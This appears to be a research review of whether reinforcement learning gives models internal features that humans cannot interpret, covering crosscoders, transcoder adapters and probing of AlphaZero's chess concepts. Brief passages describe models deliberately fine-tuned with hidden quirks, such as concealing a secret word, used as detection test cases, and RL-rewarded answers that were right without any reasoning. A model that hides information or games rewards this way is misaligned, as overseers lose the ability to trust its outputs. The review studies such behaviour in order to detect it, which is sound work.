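Three developers of the game environment rated descriptions of what had changed. Then 32 people tried to tell which of two excerpts came from later in training, with and without a description. Summaries written by language models got the highest ratings for helpfulness, but only one of the six tested improved people's accuracy. Descriptions based on groups of SAE features improved accuracy in 7 of 12 cases. As with DINOv2, people's impressions predicted their performance poorly.

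Researchers could test the internals by adapting the method of Colin and colleagues. They would run the same passages through both checkpoints, including solutions written by the RL model, and pick the features in each checkpoint that contribute most to the next token. This would match features by their role while still allowing new ones to appear. Participants would see examples of a feature, then mark the token in a new passage where they expect it to be most active. The scoring formula would also work well here. If a feature is active at only one token in 100, marking that token scores 1 and marking any other scores 0.5.

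As with automated scores, an average or median could hide changes in a small share of features, so the researchers should also test the features that changed most and report those results separately.

Whether people can interpret a feature depends partly on what they know. Someone who has never studied algebra won't recognise a feature for completing the square, but that doesn't make the feature alien. Mathematicians and programmers should therefore judge the features related to their own fields, without knowing which checkpoint each came from. If they recognise a feature that other people don't, it is specialised but still human. If they don't recognise it either, it might be alien, or the SAE might have mixed several ordinary concepts.

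Expert time is expensive, so the study should use it efficiently. In a pilot, Colin and colleagues found that testing more features gave steadier estimates than testing fewer features repeatedly. Some trials should pair a feature with another feature's examples, to measure how well people do by guessing. Features from an untrained network would provide a null baseline. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use a similar baseline in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, where they subtract the score of an untrained SAE when they match features to concepts that people have labelled.

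The choice of RL training could also affect the result. *Understanding RL Vision*, which studied an agent trained to play a platform game, proposed that RL produces more interpretable features when the training environments are more diverse. If that also holds for language models, a model trained on one narrow kind of puzzle would be the most likely to have features that even experts can't interpret.

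## Features that training adds: crosscoders and transcoder adapters

Tests of readability would be more sensitive if researchers could apply them only to the features that RL changed. Those features are hard to find with a separate SAE for each checkpoint, because researchers can't compare the SAEs' dictionaries feature by feature (*Crosscoding Through Time*, 2025). *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which avoids this problem by using a single shared dictionary.

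### One feature, two decoder vectors

The base model and the trained model read the same token, which gives two lists of activations, x_B and x_T. The crosscoder combines them into one set of feature strengths,

h = ReLU(E_B x_B + E_T x_T + b),

and then reconstructs each model's activations separately:

x̂_B = D_B h + c_B

x̂_T = D_T h + c_T.

Each feature therefore has one strength on a given token but two decoder vectors, a column of D_B and a column of D_T. If only the trained model uses the feature, including it in the base model's reconstruction would add error, so training the crosscoder shrinks the base model's vector toward zero.

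To find such features, *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* uses the ratio

r = ‖d_T‖ / (‖d_B‖ + ‖d_T‖),

where d_B and d_T are the two vectors and ‖d‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose a feature's vector is (0.1, −0.1, 0) in the base model and (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) in the RL model. The sums are 0.2 and 0.8, so r = 0.8, and the feature belongs mostly to the RL model. A ratio of 0.5 means that the models share the feature equally, and a ratio of 1 means that only the trained model has it. In the toy network from the first section, the ten human directions would have ratios of 0.5 and the ten alien ones ratios of 1.

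The ratio compares only the sizes of the vectors. A feature with the vector (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other has a ratio of 0.5, even though the two vectors are perpendicular.

### Imitation and reward on the same problems

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* trains an SFT model and an RL model from each of two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. All four learn from the same 47,000 mathematics problems. RL rewards correct final answers, while SFT imitates correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. For each trained model, the paper then trains a crosscoder on the middle layers of that model and its base.

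Most features had ratios near 0.5 after either kind of training. But SFT produced many features with ratios above 0.8, some close to 1, and left a fair number near 0. Only the base model used the features near 0. RL produced few at either extreme. A crosscoder trained on the base, SFT and RL models together showed the same contrast, as did a third pair of models based on Llama 3.1 8B.

The team attributes the contrast solely to the type of training, but the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, was also 50 times higher for SFT. As with the CKA comparisons, we can't tell how much of RL's smaller effect on the model comes from the reward and how much from the lower learning rate.

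The team also compared the 50 features with the highest ratios at each of five checkpoints from each training run. Many of SFT's top features stayed the same throughout, whereas RL's had almost no overlap from one checkpoint to the next until late in training. The researchers conclude that RL keeps exploring new features. However, they trained a new crosscoder for every checkpoint, and they warn elsewhere in the paper that the same feature number can refer to different features in different crosscoders. They don't explain how they matched features across checkpoints. Even with good matching, RL's ratios are so close together that small errors could change which features are in the top 50.

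### Switching features off

To find out which features RL's gains depend on, the team took five tests of general and scientific knowledge and picked out the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They looked for features that were more active in the RL model on these questions, and kept those that stood out in all five tests. This left 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. They switched these features off in the RL model and, separately, set them to a high value in the base model. They also tried both changes on two tests they hadn't used to choose the features.

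| Test | Correct answers the RL model lost (4B / 7B) | Wrong answers the base model corrected (4B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 46.2% / 21.9% | 36.3% / 12.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.9% / 24.4% | 36.0% / 24.4% |
| HeadQA | 21.2% / 23.8% | 21.2% / 14.3% |
| SciQ | 14.0% / 44.4% | 38.0% / 55.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.3% / 20.0% | 33.3% / 40.0% |
| LogiQA (new) | 24.5% / 24.0% | 23.3% / 24.0% |
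| PIQA (new) | 17.6% / 11.8% | 28.2% / 32.9% |

These losses are large for so few features. But the RL model starts with every answer right and the base model with every answer wrong, so any disturbance can only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. If the base model began guessing, it would get about a quarter of the answers right on a four-option test and half on PIQA, which has two options. Several of the gains are no larger than that. The team reports no control in which they altered 50 random features instead, so these results don't show that the chosen features are special.

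RL also may not have added the 50 features. The team chose them for being more active, not for having a high ratio, and the base model could apparently use them once they were amplified. The paper doesn't describe what they represent, so we don't know whether people could interpret them.

### When a shared feature looks new

The crosscoders in that study had a sparsity penalty, which can make a shared feature look as if it belongs to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways this happens. In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces one model's decoder vector to zero even though that model uses the feature. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents the same information with different features in the two models.

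Shrinkage is easy to reproduce on paper. Suppose a feature truly contributes an amount s to a model's activations and the crosscoder gives it a contribution c. The crosscoder minimises

(s − c)² + λc,

so the best c is s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. Let λ be 1, and let training strengthen a feature from 0.5 in the base model to 0.8 in the trained model. The true ratio is 0.8/1.3, or 0.62. The crosscoder's contributions are 0 and 0.3, which gives a ratio of 1. A feature that training made somewhat stronger now looks entirely new.

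Some features that seem new after SFT may therefore be old ones that SFT strengthened. Researchers can check this with latent scaling, which measures how well a seemingly new feature explains the base model's activations. They can also replace the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of tokens and doesn't shrink them.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used BatchTopK crosscoders with 32,768 features in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. They say that a model dominates a feature if it accounts for more than half of the feature's total decoder size. One of their models, JustRL, came from further RL on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which raised average accuracy on three mathematics competitions from 41.6% to 60.5%. JustRL still dominated no features. However, its starting model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so it could already have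 had some of the structure that RL created in R1.

RL changed how often existing features were active. On the same texts, a feature for "Wait" was active 34% less often in JustRL than in its starting model, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" was active 52% more often. The norm ratio doesn't measure such changes, because a feature can have equal decoder vectors in both models and still be active half as often in one of them.

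It is hard to measure how much each model uses a feature, because the crosscoder adds the two models' inputs together. When the models are nearly identical, it learns the total weight much better than how to divide it. Suppose a signal has a strength of 1 in both models. Encoder weights of 3 and 1 give the same total as weights of 2 and 2, but a researcher who feeds in only one model's activations would read 3 or 1 with the first pair and 2 with the second. Yu and colleagues solved this by putting the same model's activations into both inputs, which gives 4 with either pair. When they used only a model's own input, the active features overlapped by only about 30% with those from their method. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* used each model's own input to choose its 50 and 16 features, so the choice may be partly arbitrary.

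Yu's team also found that SFT added no features when the examples came from an RL-trained model that would later teach the same student. They suggest that SFT adds features when it trains the student to imitate a separate, stronger model. But their SFT used only 704 examples and trained a small set of added weights, so the amount of training could also explain the difference.

### Changes too small for a crosscoder

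BatchTopK reduces false alarms, but a crosscoder can still miss new features. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that standard crosscoders favour common, shared features because these reduce reconstruction error most. For example, learning a shared feature of size 1 active on 10% of tokens removes an average squared error of 0.1 per token in each model, or 0.2 in total. Learning a new feature of the same size active on 0.1% of tokens removes 0.001, in one model only. The shared feature therefore reduces the error 200 times as much, even if the new one determines the answer to every hard problem.

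Kassem and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the *difference* between the two models' activations. They reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that might differ and allowed only those to predict the difference. For part of the training text, they used responses generated by each model and ran them through both models.

The method was tested on ten positive controls, which were models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as treating a false claim as true or hiding a secret word. It found features that strengthened or suppressed the quirk, whereas existing crosscoders found none with comparable effects. The models learned these quirks from narrow sets of examples, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would detect changes from RL, but it does make JustRL's count of zero less reassuring.

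### Tool use

Another design reserves some features for each model in advance. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, applied it to Qwen2.5-3B and a version trained with RL to call software tools. One of their crosscoders reserved 819 of its 8,192 features for the RL model and another 819 for the base model, and the two models shared the rest.

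A language model described the ten RL-only features that best separated tool-use text from ordinary text. Most of the descriptions concerned the format of requests and tool calls, such as the tags around a call. Their detection scores ranged from 0.50 (chance) to 0.90 and averaged 0.70. Only four reached the team's threshold of 0.80 for an interpretable feature. The scoring was also generous, because it reused the active passages from which the model had written the descriptions.

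Those scores look poor, but the team didn't describe or score any shared or base-only features to compare them with. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to either model tend to be active more often than shared features and to respond to several unrelated things. If the base model's exclusive features are just as hard to interpret, the difficulty comes from the crosscoder and not from RL.

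The RL-only features also don't contain everything that RL changed, because some of the RL model's tendency to use tools ended up in the shared features. When the researchers passed the base model's activations through each of 48 crosscoders, the model chose a correct tool in 6.8% of cases on average, up from zero, without further training. Still, turning up a single RL-only feature raised the RL model's rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. The researchers note that this measures how readily the model calls tools, and that the base model might have called them too with a better prompt.

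### One frozen dictionary or a new one each time

A crosscoder is a compromise between freezing one dictionary for every checkpoint and training a new one each time.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared RL on easy, medium and hard problems, using a frozen dictionary from a model trained on all three. The hard problems were those the base model had failed in all eight attempts. For each feature, the researchers tracked a score that is high if the feature is active on many kinds of reasoning word and mostly inactive elsewhere. They found 5 features whose scores rose only with easy problems, 4 only with medium ones and 35 only with hard ones.

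The paper concludes that hard problems can create "qualitatively new" features, but a frozen dictionary can't show this because it would not contain a feature that existed only in the model trained on hard problems. The 35 features come from the all-problems model and became more active on words the researchers had chosen.

Training on hard problems often weakened features for reasoning and strengthened features for filler words, the letters that label points in geometry, and subscripts in mathematical notation. The model trained this way averaged 30.9% across five mathematics tests, compared with 36.7% after training on all the problems. Some rewarded solutions contained no reasoning, just an answer that happened to be right. A feature for the letters in a geometry problem is easy to interpret, so an interpretability score could stay high while the model's reasoning got worse.

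| Dictionary | Can researchers follow one feature across checkpoints? | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's, frozen | Yes | Whatever training added, except as reconstruction error |
| Final model's, frozen | Yes | Whatever training removed along the way |
| New for each checkpoint | Only after matching features | Whether the model changed or only the dictionary did |
| Crosscoder | Yes, for the models it covers | Rare changes, and changes in how often a model uses a shared feature |

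*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, starts with the base model's dictionary and continues training it on the fine-tuned model, so each feature keeps its index while its direction can change. Features may also change just because the dictionary gets more training, so a useful control would be to train a second copy for the same extra time on the base model.

Yu and colleagues trained a crosscoder before their SFT stage, then measured its reconstruction error on models it had never processed. The crosscoder explained 75.5% of the variance in the original student's activations and 75.9% after all the training, so it had not missed any large new structure. However, about a quarter of the variance was unexplained throughout, and that portion could easily include small alien features.

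### Modelling only the difference

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) keep the base model's computation unchanged and train a dictionary to supply only what that computation lacks, so they don't have to sort old features from new ones.

Their method concerns the blocks of neurons between a model's attention layers. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that imitates what such a block computes, using a few features at a time. A transcoder *adapter* works alongside the base model's block and imitates only the change that training made. If z is the input to the block, the combined output is

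MLP_base(z) + T(z),

where MLP_base is the base model's block, with its weights frozen, and T is the adapter. Everything outside these blocks, including attention, comes from the trained model. Hu and colleagues trained the adapters to match the trained model's activations and its predictions of the next token, with a penalty to keep most features inactive.

They studied two pairs of models. The first is Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was fine-tuned from it on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, without RL. The changes in that pair therefore come from SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model. The second pair is Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, whose training did include RL.

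The adapters were accurate with very few active features per token. In the 7B pair, the trained model's most likely next token differed from the base model's in 39.2% of cases. The adapter reduced this to 13.6% with an average of 0.1 active features per token, and to 9.2% with 10. Retraining all the weights in the blocks on the same data, without requiring sparsity, reduced it to 8.5%.

Hu and colleagues measured the features' readability with a detection test. Each feature was active in five of the test's ten passages, and its description was written from the passages where it was most active. They also repeated the test with passages drawn evenly from all those where the feature was active.

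| Detection score (chance is 0.50) | 7B pair (imitation) | 32B pair (includes RL) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter features, strongest passages | 0.82–0.84 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Adapter features, evenly sampled passages | 0.69–0.73 | 0.71 |
| Neurons, strongest passages | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The scorer knew that five passages were active. If it always picked five, a score of 0.83 means it found about 4.2 of them on average, and 0.71 means about 3.6. Guessing would find 2.5. This fits the earlier finding by Paulo and colleagues that descriptions written from the passages that activate a feature most strongly are often too narrow.

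For the 7B pair, another language model sorted the adapter's features by type. About 48% looked like features found in any language model, such as those for punctuation or common words. Another 37% concerned technical content in mathematics, science or code, and 9% were tied to habits of reasoning models, such as doubting an earlier step. The remaining 6% or so fell outside these groups. This small remainder is weak evidence that alien features are rare, because the model assigned types using only the words a feature promotes and at most ten of the passages that activate it most strongly. A feature that tracked an algebraic quantity humans have no name for could easily have ended up in the technical group.

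A small part of the adapter caused the most noticeable change in the model's writing. Removing 5,623 features, 2.5% of the total, cut the use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens and more than halved response length. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, AIME 2025. Altering 50,000 random features had a smaller effect on the model's hesitation. The experiment with 50 and 16 features lacked this kind of control. The features that promoted "wait" also relied mainly on what the base model already computed, so the change in reasoning style required little new computation.

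### Are added features as readable as old ones?

The scores of 0.82 to 0.84 for adapter features and 0.80 for neurons don't show that training added features at least as readable as those the model already had. Hu and colleagues trained the adapter features to be sparse, which tends to make features easier to describe, but nothing required the neurons to be sparse. Sparse features from the base model might have scored higher than the added ones, for example 0.90. For the 32B pair, the neurons also came from QwQ-32B itself, so they had been through the same training and don't represent the old model. The team scored neurons only on their strongest passages, so there are no neuron scores to compare with the adapter features' lower scores on evenly sampled passages.

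An adapter feature isn't necessarily a new concept either. Suppose a neuron in the base model adds a direction whenever the text mentions a prime number, and training makes the effect 20% stronger. The adapter then needs a feature that activates on prime numbers and adds the missing 20%. This feature is easy to describe and will raise the average score, but the model has learned no new concept. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish new computation from a slight rescaling or rotation of old computation. If most of the adapter's features are adjustments like this, a high average score is weak evidence about the few that aren't.

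The adapter may also miss the changes that are hardest to interpret. Training could spread a change over hundreds of directions at every token, and a dictionary with one or two active features per token couldn't express it. This can't have affected next-token choice much in the 7B pair, since the densest adapter came within 0.7 percentage points of unrestricted retraining. But small differences can add up over a long solution, and the adapter doesn't cover changes to attention.

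For a fairer test, researchers could train an ordinary transcoder on the base model's blocks, with the same number of active features per token as the adapter, and score both sets of features on the same evenly sampled passages. With a crosscoder, they could compare the features found only in the RL model with those found only in the base model, which would have the same tendency to be messy. In both cases they should use a method such as latent scaling to exclude features that only adjust something the base model already did. Hu and colleagues have published their adapters for QwQ-32B and its base, so much of this work would need no further training of the language models.

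## Coverage by human concepts: probing AlphaZero and language models

Researchers using a crosscoder or an adapter first find what training changed and then try to describe it. In probing, they start with a list of concepts that people use and check how many they can read from the network's activations. The share they can read is the list's coverage. Like a brain score, coverage tests containment. Unlike a dictionary of features, the list includes only concepts that someone thought to add.

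High coverage in a language model after RL is hard to interpret, because the model could have learned human concepts from human text before RL began. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a cleaner case because it learned chess through RL on games against itself, without seeing any human games. It became stronger than any human player. If reward alone led to wholly alien concepts, AlphaZero should contain few human ones.

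### Probing a chess network

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the game's result, called the value. A search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations. The network then learns to predict the moves the search produced and how the games ended.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed AlphaZero's network for 116 concepts they had programmed, such as forks and pins. They also probed it for the parts of the evaluation function in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. Each concept is a rule that turns a position into a number. The bishop pair, for instance, is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise.

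For each concept, the team computed the value c in up to 100,000 positions from recorded human games. They ran the positions through the network and recorded the activations z at the end of each of its 20 blocks of layers, 16,384 numbers per block. For concepts with a range of values, they then found the weights w and offset b that minimise

(1/N) Σ (w · zᵢ + b − cᵢ)² + λ (Σ |wⱼ| + |b|),

where N is the number of positions. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the block. On new positions, its score is

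r² = 1 − Σ (cᵢ − ĉᵢ)² / Σ (cᵢ − c̄)²,

where ĉ is the prediction and c̄ the average value of the concept. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the team rescaled accuracy so that guessing also scores 0.

They repeated this for every block and for many checkpoints over a million training steps, fitting a new probe each time. As a control, they ran the same regression on the raw board description. If this simpler probe can predict a concept, such as the number of pieces, then predicting it from the network's activations is no evidence about what the network learned.

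| Concept | How well the probes read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall evaluation | r² above 0.75 after 10 blocks, from 64,000 training steps on |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | High, and rising from block to block |
| Material imbalance | Best in an early block, much worse in later ones |
| Pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | Low everywhere |
| Number of pieces | High even from the raw board |

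Early in training, probes could barely predict the overall evaluation from the network's activations. Their scores began to improve only after 16,000 steps, so the later score is a result of training. A second training run gave very similar results.

A low score is weaker evidence. Many of the unreadable concepts involve pawns, and the penalty may be the reason. Pawns can stand on many squares, and a probe limited to a few activations can't track them all.

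Material imbalance compares the kinds of pieces each side has. The team reports that the linear probe's r² for this concept drops in the later blocks after about 100,000 training steps. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the later blocks as giving worse results at every stage of training, so the drop may be due more to depth than to further training. An early block still carried the concept. The network may use it there and then discard it, or later store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

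The largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall evaluation show that the probe had found AlphaZero's own estimate of who is winning, which is similar to Stockfish's but not the same concept. In 12 of the positions with these errors, the probe's evaluation was more favorable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches further when captures are pending, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for them, but AlphaZero's network does.

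### Concepts missing from human games

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that no human list would contain. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one 75 rating points stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position, the search had found a best line of play and several inferior ones. The team looked for a vector v with the smallest possible Σ |vⱼ| such that

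v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the best line and of an inferior one. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as printed, so in practice the method presumably requires a minimum gap.) The vector stands for whatever the best line has more of, and nobody has to name it in advance.

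Most of these vectors were useless or familiar, so the team filtered them twice. The first filter tested teachability. For each concept, the team took an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. They kept the concept if training on its examples improved the checkpoint's test performance more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

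The second filter tested for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, then extracted the main directions of activity from each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from human games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both.

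Near the end of the network's shared layers, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games spanned 7,857. McGrath and colleagues had used only positions from human games, so their probes may have missed activity that arises mainly in AlphaZero's own games. But people may still be able to understand a concept that is rare in human games, since it may be rare because they seldom reach the positions where it applies.

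Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
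| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 25% | 47% |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but sacrificing a queen for long-term advantage goes against what players learn. Probes for "king safety" and "material" might detect each concept involved in this plan without detecting how AlphaZero combined them.

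The study is a small proof of concept. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But given those counts, the standard error must be at least 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The team also acknowledges that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. A control group that studied equally strange lines from unrelated concepts would have tested this.

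The study also does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is foreign to humans. The teachability filter favours concepts that another network can learn from a few examples, so it may have excluded any that people could never grasp.

### Coverage and completeness

A network can contain every concept on a list and still base much of its play on something else. For a list of K concepts,

coverage = (1/K) Σ 1[sₖ − bₖ > m],

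where sₖ is the probe's score for concept k, bₖ is the score of a control, and 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The margin m is a matter of judgment. McGrath and colleagues point out that no value of r² between 0 and 1 clearly separates concepts that are present from concepts that are absent.

Completeness is the share of the network's decision-relevant activation that the list explains:

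completeness = 1 − Σ ‖uᵢ − ûᵢ‖² / Σ ‖uᵢ − ū‖².

Here uᵢ is the activation on input i, with each direction scaled by how strongly it affects the output, and ū is its average. The prediction ûᵢ comes from a regression on the values of all K concepts. Completeness measures how well the concepts predict the network's activations, which is the reverse of coverage. Muzellec and Kar similarly predicted artificial units from monkey neurons.

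Suppose a list of 100 concepts explains 80 of 100 units of decision-relevant variance before RL. RL does not change those concepts, but it adds 60 more units of variance that are unrelated to them.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Listed concepts that probes can read | 100 | 100 |
| Variance the list explains | 80 | 80 |
| Variance it doesn't explain | 20 | 80 |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% |
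| Completeness | 80% | 50% |

Coverage doesn't move, although half of what drives the model's decisions now lies outside the list.

Completeness would fall in the same way if RL had added ordinary concepts that nobody had listed, so experts would still have to examine the unexplained part. Completeness can also overstate how much the listed concepts cover. If an unnamed quantity has a correlation of 0.9 with a listed concept, 81% of its variance counts as explained.

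No one seems to have measured the completeness of AlphaZero's internals in this sense, but McGrath's team came close for one output. They predicted the network's value from six Stockfish concepts, using

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b),

and followed the weights through training. Material began to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. A good fit would show that the six concepts account for the value, but the choice of moves could still depend on much else.

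The team also split each block's activations into 36 factors, 720 in all, without using a list of human concepts. Some were easy to interpret, such as one in the third block that counted how many of the opponent's pieces could reach each square. But most factors in later blocks remained unexplained. They might be concepts that humans don't have, or 36 might have been the wrong number of factors.

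### What a list can't contain

Any method that tests for a fixed list of concepts can miss concepts that people understand but that aren't on the list. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches a vision network for units that match visual concepts people have labelled in images. A unit that matches none of the labels counts as uninterpretable, even if a person could easily describe it. If RL produced many such units, we could tell from the number of matches that something had changed, but not whether the new units represented alien concepts or human ones missing from the labels.

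Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that longer lists of human concepts would not solve the problem. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even concepts that look shared will differ. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, because the familiar word encourages researchers to assume that the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment. The 12 chess positions with a queen to capture support their point, since "Stockfish's evaluation" was also only roughly the right name.

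They discuss the objection that existing words are enough because a long description can express any concept. They accept that this may be possible but think such descriptions are too cumbersome to use. Probing demands even more of a description, because researchers need to label thousands of inputs with it. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using tactical ideas against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends. That description is fair, but no one could use it to label 100,000 positions.

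Hewitt and colleagues propose teaching models new words by training only the numbers that represent those words. One of their words stands for the model's own idea of a good answer. Researchers could extend a concept list in a similar way by giving unexplained directions provisional names and looking for those directions in later checkpoints.

### What the probe itself contributes

Probing can also overstate coverage if a powerful probe learns the concepts by itself. Control tasks are meant to expose this problem. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* measured the effect on ELMo, an older language model, using 45 part-of-speech tags. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on random tags, where each word always gets the same random tag.

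| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units also learned nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% is little evidence about ELMo. McGrath's team also used random targets as a control, but drew a new random number for every position. What a probe learns from one position therefore doesn't help with the next, so this control can't show whether a probe can learn a rule by itself.

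A fall in selectivity after RL wouldn't prove that a concept had weakened. The same linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because individual words are easier to identify in the first layer. If RL made words easier to identify, control accuracy would rise and selectivity would fall, even if the representation lost no grammatical information. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the paper's own probe learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy, which made it appear the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe, since the representation may contain the information needed for the control task.

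The control should therefore preserve the shortcut that a probe is likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat these controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing scores 0.5.

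An untrained network is another useful control. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) tested whether small language models represent who did what to whom. With a simple readout, the largest pretrained model scored 44.7 out of 100 for finding the words that answered questions such as "Who took a walk?" The same model with random transformer weights scored 26.1, so pretraining accounts for less than half of the 44.7. The word embeddings were also trained in both cases, which gave even the random network some help. If RL lowered the score from 44.7 to 40, the model would have lost a quarter of its advantage over the random network.

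### Readable but unused

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available, not how the network uses it. Griffiths and Musolesi found neurons that responded selectively to the agent, the one who performs an action. Switching these neurons off hurt performance in their small models, but in the large ones the neurons hindered performance. A probe or a description could identify them as "agent neurons" in either case.

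An earlier version of the grandmaster study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tested use more directly. The researchers took known strategic themes, each with 100 puzzles, and found a vector v for each theme. They then shifted AlphaZero's activations z toward it:

z̃ = (1 − α) z + αβ (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) v,

where α and β set the size of the shift. AlphaZero solved more of the puzzles on that theme, and the vectors that had identified their theme most accurately helped most. These directions can therefore influence its moves, though the experiment doesn't show how much AlphaZero ordinarily relies on them.

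The network's play provides a further check. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of McGrath's co-authors, compared games between checkpoints before seeing the other results. He noticed that the version from 16,000 steps lost games because it misjudged material, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. His observations roughly match the order in which the concepts began to predict the network's value.

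### Moved or lost

McGrath's team trained a new probe for every checkpoint, so their scores show whether a concept was readable, but not whether it stayed in the same place in the network's activations. To compare a model before and after RL, researchers should also run the base model's probe, unchanged, on the RL model.

| Base model's probe on the RL model | New probe on the RL model | Likely explanation |
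|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The concept is still readable in roughly the same direction |
| Fails | Works | The concept moved |
| Fails | Fails | The concept is gone, or a linear probe can no longer read it |

If the old probe fails but a newly trained one succeeds, people can still read the concept from the network's representations. A researcher who tested only the old probe would wrongly report that the network had lost the concept.

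Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, looked for such movement in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The RL version came from someone else's training run on grade-school mathematics, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this common RL method, the model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Nabi gave both versions the same 400 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half factual questions, matched for length. The direction that separates the two kinds of prompt is

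d = average activations for mathematics − average activations for facts.

The cosine similarity between the base model's direction and the RL model's averaged only 0.453 across the 28 layers, with a low of 0.173 near the middle of the network. Although the direction changed, new probes separated the prompts almost perfectly in both versions, with an AUROC of 1.00.

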